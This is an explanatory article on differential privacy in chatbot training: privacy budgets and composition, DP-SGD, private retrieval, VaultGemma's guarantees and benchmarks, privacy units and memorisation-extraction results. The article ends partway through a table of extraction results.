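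### Adding up epsilon

The simplest rule is basic composition. If a company runs k procedures on the same data, and each is differentially private with its own ε and δ, then all the outputs together satisfy

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

total δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k

The rule follows from how evidence combines. Suppose δ is zero and two answers with independent noise can each multiply an observer's odds by at most e^0.1. Together they can multiply the odds by at most e^0.1 × e^0.1, which is e^0.2. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state the rule for an attacker who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The rule also covers separate organisations that hold data on the same person and do not coordinate, as Steinke (2022) notes in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*.

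Some weaker definitions of privacy do not add up this way. Steinke and Ullman give an example with two programs that both seem safe if an attacker knows nothing about the data in advance. The first publishes everyone's yes-or-no answers after randomly changing nearly half of them. The second takes a guess at the full list of answers and publishes the true list if the guess is noticeably better than chance. Almost nobody could make such a guess unaided, but the first program's output is accurate enough to make the second publish the true list. Differential privacy's limit has to hold whatever an attacker already knows, which rules out the second program.

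Basic composition assumes the worst case, in which every answer shifts the observer's belief in the same direction by the maximum amount. With Laplace noise, Steinke shows that this requires the noise in all the answers to have the same sign. For 100 answers, the probability is about one in 10^30. Usually, some answers suggest that the vet's data is present and others suggest that it is absent, and much of the evidence cancels out.

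Advanced composition uses this cancellation to give a lower total ε in exchange for a small extra δ, written δ′. Kairouz and colleagues give the standard formula for k queries that each have the same ε and δ:

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

total δ = kδ + δ′

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, with δ = 0 for each query and δ′ = one in a million, the first term is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or 1.05. The second is 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8), or 5.26. The total ε is about 6.3, compared with 10 from adding the ε values of the queries. Steinke's sharper formula replaces the first term with kε²/2 and gives about 5.8.

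| Queries | ε of each | Simple sum | Advanced composition, standard formula | Advanced composition, Steinke's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 224.4 | 102.6 |

The saving is large for 1,000 queries, but in the first and last rows advanced composition is worse than simple addition. At ε = 0.1, simple addition gives the lower total for up to 34 queries, because there are too few answers for the cancellation to matter. Once each query's ε reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, the first term of the standard formula alone is at least as large as the simple sum, so the formula cannot give a lower total for any number of queries. All of these totals are valid upper limits, so a company may use the lowest.

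Kairouz and colleagues also worked out the tightest limit on the total ε that holds for every set of procedures with given values of ε and δ. For 100 queries at ε = 1, it is about 83.5, according to Zhang's *From One Query to Many* (2026). At ε = 2, it is 199.6, compared with 200 from simple addition. A company that allows a large ε for each query cannot expect better arithmetic to reduce the total much, although a detailed analysis of its particular procedures sometimes gives a lower figure.

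Even the improved total of 6.3 is a weak guarantee. Setting aside the one-in-a-million allowance, 100 answers can raise an observer's belief that the company used the vet's data from 50% to as much as 99.8%, compared with 52.5% for a single answer. That allowance, δ′, is also too large for a service with ten million users, and reducing it to one in a billion raises the total ε to 7.5.

### Why noise needs a budget

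Suppose a company adds fresh Laplace noise at ε = 1 each time someone requests the number of users who asked about Parkinson's. The true count is 412 if the vet asked and 411 if she didn't. An attacker who makes the request 100 times and averages the replies reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 users to 0.14. If he guesses that the vet asked whenever the average is above 411.5, he will be right more than 99.9% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because the total ε of the 100 answers is about 83.5 even by the best general accounting, and a guarantee with an ε that high provides almost no protection.

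The company could store its first answer and repeat it whenever someone asks the same question, which causes no further privacy loss. But as Steinke and Ullman explain, this does not help against an attacker who asks many different questions about overlapping groups, as in Dinur and Nissim's attack.

A hard privacy budget limits the total privacy loss across all questions. In the version in OpenDP's course slides, the company sets a total ε before anyone asks a question. The system answers a question only if enough of the budget remains, then subtracts that question's ε. Refusing is safe because the decision depends on the remaining budget, whereas a reviewer who looks for dangerous questions may have to consult the data.

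If a total ε of 1 is divided equally among 100 questions, each answer has ε = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of about 141 users. An attacker who uses all 100 questions on the Parkinson's count can average the noise down to about 14 users before the system stops answering. Using the whole budget on one answer would be more accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.4 users. Either way, his belief cannot exceed the 73% that ε = 1 allows.

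A single privacy budget has to cover everyone who could share answers. If the total budget is ε = 1, a weekly topic report at ε = 0.1 would use it up in ten weeks. After that, the company has to stop reporting on those chats or admit to a larger total ε. The values of ε add up in the same way when a company trains several models on the same chats.

### Prompts to a finished model

Prompts to a finished model do not use up the privacy budget, because of a property called post-processing. If a company computes an output with differential privacy, the same ε and δ cover anything people later do with that output, provided they do not go back to the raw data. They can round a published count, chart it or combine it with public records. If the output is a trained model, they can prompt it a billion times, copy it or train it further on unrelated text.

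The proof starts with any set of replies, such as all those that mention the vet's diagnosis. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, then the models that answer a certain prompt with a reply in that set form a group of possible outputs of the training procedure. The definition of differential privacy already limits how much the vet's chats can change the probability of training a model in any such group, so the same limit applies to the probability of getting a reply in the set. The result still holds if the chatbot picks its words partly at random, as most do, because that randomness does not depend on her chats.

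More prompts can still extract more training text from a model. Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that researchers should measure memorisation over many attempts, because a model that doesn't produce a training passage on the first try may produce it later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a formula that *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses. When p is 0.1%, the probability of at least one success is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99.3% for 5,000.

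This is compatible with a fixed ε because ε limits only how much more likely the whole attack, with all its prompts, is to succeed against a model trained with the vet's chats than against one trained without them. In an invented case, an attacker sends a million prompts and counts the attack as a success if any reply says that the island's vet has Parkinson's. A model trained without her chats might produce such a reply by chance. If the attack would succeed against 0.1% of such models, then at ε = 2 it can succeed against at most 0.74% of models trained with her chats, plus δ. If the attacker sends more prompts and the chance rate rises to 1%, the limit rises to 7.4%, plus δ, while ε remains 2.

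The comparison also shows why a large ε can protect some secrets much better than others. Suppose the vet's chats contain a random 16-digit recovery code that appears nowhere else. If a model that wasn't trained on her chats gave a million replies with one code each, the chance that any of them contained hers would be at most one in ten billion. Training on her chats with ε = 8 could raise that chance to at most about one in 3.4 million, plus δ. Her diagnosis is much easier to guess, so the same ε gives it far less protection.

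Extraction tests, such as those Google ran on VaultGemma, a language model it trained with differential privacy, can try only a limited number of prompts. The differential privacy guarantee also covers all the prompts that nobody has tried. Capping the number of prompts per user may slow an attack, but it does not reduce ε. A model trained without differential privacy has no such limit on how much an attacker could learn from further prompts.

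The post-processing guarantee stops applying once the company returns to the raw chats. If it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on stored conversations, that choice is a query to those conversations and adds to the total privacy loss. Fixing a finished model by training it further on the same chats also adds to the total.

### Chatbots that look up stored chats

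In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. A company might let its chatbot search old conversations for useful examples. If another user asks how to tell a bank about an illness, the program might retrieve the vet's letter, and the chatbot could repeat details from it.

When a program retrieves stored chats to answer a prompt, the prompt is also a query to those chats. The ε from training does not cover the reply, because the program reads the raw chats again to produce it. Each such reply needs its own noise and has its own ε. A program that retrieves only a user's own chats and shows the reply only to her does not reveal them to other users.

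A method in Zhang's survey shows how quickly the total privacy loss can grow. It randomly divides the retrieved documents into groups, has the model propose the next word separately for each group, and releases a noisy majority vote. To limit privacy loss, it does this only where the documents would change what the model writes. Even so, it mostly needs an ε of at least 10 per answer to outperform a model without retrieval. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 per answer, 100 answers have a total ε of 1,000 and a total δ of 0.01. The best general accounting lowers that total ε by less than 0.0001.

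Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, reduced the total privacy loss by giving each document its own budget. Their system deducts from a document's budget only when the document is relevant enough to a question, so any number of unrelated questions leaves the budget intact. Once the budget runs out, the system stops using the document. In tests on general-knowledge questions and on a collection of about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, the system gave reasonably useful answers to 100 or more questions with a total ε of about 10.

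An ε of 10 is still large, and it applies to each document, so a person with 20 documents in the collection could have a total ε of 200. The system also loses its most useful documents first. Zhang, who co-wrote *Private-RAG*, calculates that if each document can be used only once, as in the main experiments, a document relevant to 1% of questions has a half-life of about 70 questions, and one relevant to a quarter of questions has a half-life of less than three. The approach suits a service whose users ask unrelated questions better than one where many users ask about the same problems.

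*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) proposes using private documents only when the model's public knowledge is insufficient. It also warns that earlier methods for saving privacy budget use some of it themselves, because deciding which documents to read depends on private data.

None of these methods lets a chatbot show the original chats as its sources. Zhang points out that the probability of displaying the vet's letter can be at most δ, because a chatbot could not display the letter if it were not in the collection. A chatbot that always shows the letter when it is relevant would need a δ of 1, which provides no protection.

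A company can use differential privacy once to write a synthetic collection of chats, then let the chatbot search only that collection. Every reply is then post-processing, which adds no privacy loss, so the company can answer any number of questions at the original ε. One such system in Zhang's survey uses ε = 10 for the whole collection. The company has to write the synthetic chats before it knows what users will ask, and later replies can't use any detail missing from them.

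## Training a language model with differential privacy

A finished model has a fixed ε only if the company trained it with differential privacy. Developers usually train neural networks this way using differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. DP-SGD limits how far any one example can move the model, then adds noise to hide the influence that remains. An example is whatever piece of text the training program handles separately, such as a message or a fixed-length sequence.

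### One step of DP-SGD

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how changing that parameter would affect the model's error. In ordinary training, the program averages the gradients of a batch of examples, moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

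Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, describe a modified cycle. In outline, the program has to:

1. Draw a random batch by including each example with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed length C if it is longer than that.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
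5. Add Gaussian noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, C is 1, and the vet's message has the gradient (3, 4). The gradient's length is √(3² + 4²), or 5, so the program divides both numbers by 5 and gets (0.6, 0.8). The result points in the same direction but has a length of 1. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of only 0.5, so the program leaves it unchanged.

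If the other clipped gradients in the batch add up to (2.0, −1.5), the total is (2.6, −0.7) with the vet's message and (2.0, −1.5) without it. These totals are 1 apart, which is the most that any one message can change the total. With σ = 2, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, so an observer who sees one noisy total learns little about whether her message was in the batch.

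Without clipping, a very unusual message could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be guaranteed to hide it. Clipping only the batch average would not help, because one huge gradient could still determine the average's direction. The clipping threshold C affects accuracy but not ε, since the noise grows in proportion to C. Lowering C reduces the noise but discards more information about how strongly each example should move the model.

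DP-SGD takes more computation than ordinary training because it needs a separate gradient for each example. Balle and McKenna (2025) warn in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* that it is also hard to implement correctly for large models. Their software library supplies tested code for clipping, noise and batch selection.

### Adding up the steps

Each training step queries the data, so the privacy losses add up. A program called a privacy accountant computes the total. The arithmetic is simplest in full-batch training, where every step uses all the examples.

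Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) measures privacy loss with a single number, ρ (rho). It limits the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities differ with and without one example. The Rényi divergence is defined for each order λ above 1, and larger orders give more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. A procedure satisfies zCDP if the divergence of every order λ is at most ρ × λ. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) credits the definition to a 2016 paper by Bun and Steinke.

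A full-batch step with noise multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the values of ρ simply add. For T steps, the total and its conversion to ε are:

ρ = T/(2σ²)

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With T = 2,000 and σ = 100, ρ is 2,000/20,000, or 0.1. For a δ of one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so ε is 0.1 + 2√1.38, or about 2.45. Converting each step separately and using basic composition would give a total ε of about 105 and a total δ of 0.002 for the same noise.

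The program adds the noise to a total over all the examples, so even a noise multiplier of 100 adds little noise to the average. With ten million examples and C set to 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.00001. Training for longer requires more noise to keep ε the same. Four times as many steps would raise ρ to 0.4 and ε to about 5.1, and the company would have to double σ to bring ε back to 2.45.

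The conversion formula slightly overstates ε. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) quotes an exact formula for Gaussian noise, which gives an ε of about 1.99 for the same 2,000 steps. Two companies could therefore train in the same way and truthfully report different values of ε, one 2.45 and the other 1.99.

These calculations assume that the attacker sees the noisy total from every step, although companies normally release only the final model. Keeping the intermediate steps secret does not generally justify a lower ε for DP-SGD, according to a result by Annamalai that the same paper cites.

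### How random batches lower the noise needed

Full-batch training is impractical with billions of examples. Drawing small random batches saves computation and improves privacy, because most steps do not use the vet's message and an observer does not know which ones do.

Suppose a step would have an ε of 1 if a user's message were always in the batch, but the message has only a 1% chance of being included. The other 99% of the time, her message has no effect on the step's output. When it is included, it can make any given set of outputs at most e (about 2.718) times as likely. Overall, those outputs become at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.718, or about 1.017, times as likely, so the step's ε falls from 1 to about 0.017.

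This method, called Poisson subsampling, gives each example an independent chance of inclusion at every step, so an example may appear in several batches or in none. Chua and colleagues calculated its effect on ε over 10,000 steps that use each example once on average, with a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.5 and a δ of one in a million. With Poisson subsampling, ε is below 1.96, compared with about 11 when the program works through the data in a fixed order. Reaching 1.96 with the fixed order would take a noise multiplier of about 2.3, more than four times as high.

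### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and published its weights (the values of its parameters). The model has one billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its earlier model Gemma 2. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

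Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences in an average batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. A noise multiplier this small can give ε = 2 because each batch contains only a tiny random share of the data. The 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and δ is close to one divided by that number. The usual advice is to make δ much smaller, which would give a stronger guarantee.

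Google chose these settings using scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and the resources used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived these laws in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* by training models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They found that the error depended mainly on the model's size, the number of training steps, and the ratio of noise to batch size, so they could predict results for many combinations of ε, data and computing power without training a model for each.

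The ratio explains why private training needs such large batches. For a given σ, the noise in the total is the same whether a batch has 1,000 examples or 500,000, so it matters far less when the program divides the total by 500,000. Large batches take more computing power, so when computing power is fixed, the best choice is usually to train a much smaller model. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

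Ordinary training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 for differentially private training with an ε of 1 to 10. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter. Its final error was within 1% of the predicted value.

Beyond a certain point, more computing power barely improves a model trained with differential privacy unless the company also gets more data or accepts a larger ε. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the best achievable model has about 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a billion-parameter model could need data from a billion people at ε ≈ 10. They assume that each person contributes one sequence. A chat service could collect many more sequences from the same number of users, but protecting everything a user writes is harder than protecting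 one sequence.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
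| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This comparison is fair for some of the tests but too favourable to VaultGemma on others. GPT-2 scores almost nine points higher on HellaSwag, and VaultGemma's score on ARC-Challenge is barely better than guessing among four answers. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is only partly due to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

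To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. It found none, whereas every earlier Gemma model had repeated some of its training text. The test covered only a small fraction of the data. It also checked only for long passages, so it could not show whether the model had memorised a short fact such as a diagnosis. Other researchers have since run further extraction tests.

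As of December 2026, nobody appears to have pretrained a language model larger than VaultGemma with differential privacy. In January, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credited the VaultGemma team with the first billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch. Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) still used VaultGemma as their example of private training at production scale in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June conference talk about Google's work. Most of the talk was about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

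### Made-up facts

Benchmarks with fixed answers do not measure how often a model invents things when it writes freely. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A second model split the results into claims and checked each one against the real article.

For science articles, the checker found that 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2, which has twice as many parameters but was trained on the same mix of data. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though its training ended before any of these articles existed and VaultGemma had probably been trained on them. For articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%, but many of the products in those articles did not exist when OpenAI trained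 GPT-2.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model with six billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before. On the AI articles, the share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model gained nothing measurable at ε = 8. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and private fine-tuning at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, but human judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's writing.

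These private models filled gaps in what they had learned with wrong details, when ideally they would have said less. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words. The effect is somewhat like raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a chatbot's word choices are. Unlike a higher temperature, the noise can also change which words the model ranks highest.

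In another experiment, they trained a small model on invented facts and varied how often each fact appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts even at that rate. The thresholds would differ for a large chat service, which can use much bigger batches and so reduce the noise in each average. But the experiment shows that a model can fail to learn harmless rare facts for the same reason it fails to learn the vet's diagnosis.

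This drawback may matter less for a company that uses chats mainly to improve a chatbot's manner or its ability to follow instructions. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of the knowledge their model had from pretraining. The risk is greater if the company wants the model to learn new facts from what users write.

### Learning from user feedback

Companies also train chatbots by rewarding good answers. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) studies a version in which a program can check the answers. The model writes eight solutions to each maths problem, the program compares their final answers with the correct one, and training makes the solutions whose answers match more likely.

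All eight solutions come from the same prompt, so Zhao and colleagues combine them into one gradient per prompt and clip it once. If the training program clipped each solution's gradient separately, removing one prompt could change the total by up to eight times C, and hiding that change would take eight times as much noise. The researchers also score each solution only against the other seven for the same prompt. Scoring it against the whole batch would let one prompt change the gradients of others, and the proof would no longer hold.

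Fine-tuning at ε = 8 raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 49.1% to 51.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 70.7% to 74.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A control run with the same clipping and noise but no rewards stayed close to the starting scores, so the model learned from the rewards.

The private runs achieved 85% and 90% of the gains from training without privacy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they achieved only 45%, or 4.7 of the 10.5 points gained without privacy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that privacy reduces the gains more when a model has more to learn. If so, the maths results are too optimistic for a company that expects large improvements from its users' chats. About half of the gain on MATH came from presenting answers in the required format.

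Most chats have no answer key. Zhao and colleagues describe three ways to learn privately from people's preferences:

- **A private reward model.** The company uses differential privacy to train a model that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to score well with it. Post-processing covers the second stage, but only if that stage does not use private chats as prompts.
- **Private updates to the chatbot.** The company applies clipping and noise while training the chatbot itself, as in the maths experiments.
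- **Synthetic instructions.** The company privately fine-tunes a model that writes artificial user requests, then trains the chatbot on those with ordinary methods.

The first approach suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It would protect the vet's rating of a draft letter, but not the letter itself if the company trained the chatbot on her request.

### Shuffled batches

The ε a company reports is correct only if its program draws batches the way the calculation assumes. The calculation often assumes Poisson subsampling, which produces batches of varying size that AI chips and software handle badly. Many developers instead shuffle the data, cut it into equal batches and work through them in order, but still report the ε for Poisson subsampling. The practice goes back to the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, in which Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled "for efficiency" and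 assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

Chua and colleagues give an example of how large the error can be. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson subsampling but more than 10.99 for shuffled batches. Leaving δ aside, the reported Poisson figure would mean that an observer's belief that the company used the vet's message can rise from 50% to at most 88%, while the true figure allows a rise to 99.998%.

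Shuffling protects less because it puts every message in exactly one batch on each pass through the data. When batches are the same size, even the totals from batches without the vet's message can help an observer work out which batch contains it. Chua and colleagues proved the gap using a worst-case dataset, so a real attacker may learn much less. But ε bounds the worst case, so a company cannot substitute a figure calculated for a different program.

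Developers can avoid the problem with little loss of accuracy and little extra computation. *Scalable DP-SGD* describes a method that fixes the batch size in advance, fills small batches with blank examples, randomly drops examples from any batch that is too large, and adjusts the privacy accounting for this. With the same noise, the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on shuffled data. Google used the method for VaultGemma and found that blank examples made up less than 2% of each batch. Even so, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still favour shuffling.

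### Tuning runs

Before the final training run, developers usually try several values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. If they use private data for these trials, the trials also reveal something about that data, even if nobody outside the company sees the trial models.

Papernot and Steinke give an example with a simple classifier trained on 40 points. Adding eight outliers changes which setting gives the best accuracy, so someone who knows only the chosen setting could infer that the outliers were in the data. They constructed the example to show that this leak is possible, and a single setting can usually reveal very little.

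Releasing the best of several trained models can reveal more about the training data than releasing a model trained only once. With ten models, each at ε = 2 and δ = 0, the total ε in the worst case is 20. Papernot and Steinke prove that the company can get a much lower total by drawing the number of runs at random from a suitable distribution and keeping that number secret. The total is then twice the ε of one run, or 4, regardless of the average number of runs. They also give rules for DP-SGD, where δ is above zero, under which the total privacy loss either does not depend on the expected number of runs or grows slowly with it.

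In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) note that private tuning methods often still raise ε considerably compared with a single training run. They reduce this increase by tuning on a small random subset of the data. Tuning on public text doesn't raise ε, but the best settings for public text may not be the best for chats.

Researchers often leave tuning out of the total privacy loss they report. Zhao and colleagues state that their ε = 8 covers each reported run but not the pilot runs used to choose its settings, and that this omission is normal in work on private fine-tuning. VaultGemma's ε likewise follows from the settings of its final run. If Google chose those settings by experimenting on the same documents, the total privacy loss is higher than 2.0.

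### Pretraining on web text

Most developers who use differential privacy apply it only to fine-tuning, because starting from an ordinary pretrained model gives much better results. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives an example from image recognition. A model trained privately from scratch reached 39.2% accuracy on a standard test at ε = 8, while one first pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

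The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues write that the pretraining text gets "absolutely no privacy", and the model may still repeat passages from it. They object to calling such a model "privacy-preserving", because if it revealed someone's details, the only explanation that person would get is that their data was not in the dataset the developer chose to protect.

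Developers often defend the practice by saying that web text is already public. Tramèr and colleagues reply that people post information about themselves for a particular purpose, that others post about them without their knowledge, and that some information goes online by mistake. If a local news site once mentioned the vet's illness, a chatbot could repeat it even if the company had fine-tuned on her chats with a very small ε. She could not easily tell where the chatbot had learned it.

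Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that published results show how well private fine-tuning works on sensitive data. Researchers often test it on public datasets that closely resemble the pretraining data, so the model may have learned most of what it needs during pretraining. Medical records, for example, may have little in common with web text, so a model would have to learn more from them during fine-tuning, despite the added noise.

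One suggestion is to pretrain only on carefully selected sources or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. A chat company's pretrained model may be an earlier version that was trained on users' conversations without differential privacy. In that case, fine-tuning it with differential privacy on new chats does nothing to protect the old ones.

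## Whether the guarantee protects a message, a user or a person mentioned

The two datasets in the definition of differential privacy differ by one privacy unit, which can be a message, a fixed-length sequence of tokens, a whole conversation, or everything one user has written. A value of ε means little unless the company also states the unit, because ε = 2 for each message protects a user much less than ε = 2 for her whole history.

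### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose the vet mentions her Parkinson's in 13 conversations over a year, in three messages each time, which makes 39 messages in all. The first conversation is about the letter to her bank, and later ones are about medication, travel insurance and hiring an assistant. Four companies each train a model on these conversations and report ε = 2, but they use different privacy units.

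| Privacy unit | Units that mention her illness | ε for all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 39 | 78 |
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 20 (depends on where the program cuts the text) | 40 |
| Conversation | 13 | 26 |
| User | 1 | 2 |

The last column multiplies ε by the number of units. The first company's claim is true, but it only compares the model with one trained on her other 38 messages, and that model could also have learned about her illness. The guarantee would give real protection to a recovery code she typed only once. With conversations as the unit, her total ε is still 26, which lets the odds rise by a factor of about 200 billion.

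In practice, "user" means an account. If the vet has two accounts, her ε is 4. A family that shares one account counts as a single user.

A sequence is an especially poor unit of protection for chats. According to the technical report on *VaultGemma*, Google packed short documents together and split long ones to fill its 1,024-token sequences. If a company did this with chats, one sequence could contain messages from several strangers, and a long conversation could span several sequences. Google also included some documents up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit under its guarantee.

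In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google writes that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide it if many sequences contain information about it. Google considered sequences a natural choice for its mixture of web pages, code and articles, but writes that user-level privacy would be better where data clearly map to users. Chats map clearly to users because each one comes from an account. The product page for *VaultGemma* less carefully describes differential privacy as a way "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples", without explaining that one person may have many examples.

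An attacker may be able to detect that a person's data was used in training without recovering any single message. Northeastern University's *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* describes attacks that infer whether a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular user's data. The attacker needs only a few samples of the user's writing, and these don't have to be in the training data. Some of the attacks succeeded almost every time. A guarantee that protects each message separately does not directly limit this kind of attack, because the attacker can combine evidence from all of a user's messages.

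### The rule for groups of records

A guarantee for one record also implies a weaker guarantee for several. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for each record, then for any k records together

ε becomes kε

δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The proof removes the records one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^ε, plus δ, so after k removals the factor is e^(kε). Later factors also multiply the earlier δ terms, which therefore add up to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). This sum equals the expression above.

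The table applies the rule to VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence.

| Sequences | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 |

With 13 sequences, δ is above 1. The inequality is then always true, because no probability exceeds 1, so the rule gives no guarantee. Every sequence that mentions the vet's illness counts, even if she describes it differently each time.

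With a larger ε, the guarantee fails after fewer contributions from the same person. Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on maths problems at ε = 8, warn that the unit their guarantee protects "is a prompt, not a person". They set δ to one divided by ten times the number of prompts, or about 0.000014. For someone who contributed two prompts, ε would be 16 and δ about 0.04. For three prompts, the rule gives no guarantee.

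The general rule is often too pessimistic because it has to hold for every differentially private procedure, including one in which all the copies affect the result at the same time. In DP-SGD, copies of a passage usually fall into different batches. Over VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps, two given sequences had about a one in 6,000 chance of ever sharing a batch.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) derived the tightest possible limit on privacy loss for DP-SGD when each user has at most a fixed number of records. Their calculation accounts for how many of one user's records each random batch is likely to contain. They compared it with the general rule for a run of 2,000 steps, with a 1% chance of each record entering each batch and δ fixed at one in a million. Their ε grew almost in proportion to the number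 of records per user, while the general rule's grew exponentially. At two of the three noise levels tested, the general rule gave no finite ε once users had enough records.

A company that trains on individual messages can use this calculation to state an ε per user, but it first has to know the largest number of messages any user contributed.

### An extraction test on repeated text

Google found no memorisation when it tested about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test missed the text most likely to leak. Google spread its samples evenly across its data sources, so most of the samples probably occurred only once in the training data, and language models almost never memorise such text.

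Diwan and colleagues instead used 100-token passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The first half of each passage had only one continuation anywhere in the Pile, and the second half could not simply repeat itself or copy the first. The researchers started with 15,000 passages from an existing benchmark and kept 14,460 after converting them to VaultGemma's tokens. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the model's continuation with the original.

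| Model | Exact match, one attempt | At most 10% different, one attempt | Exact match, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
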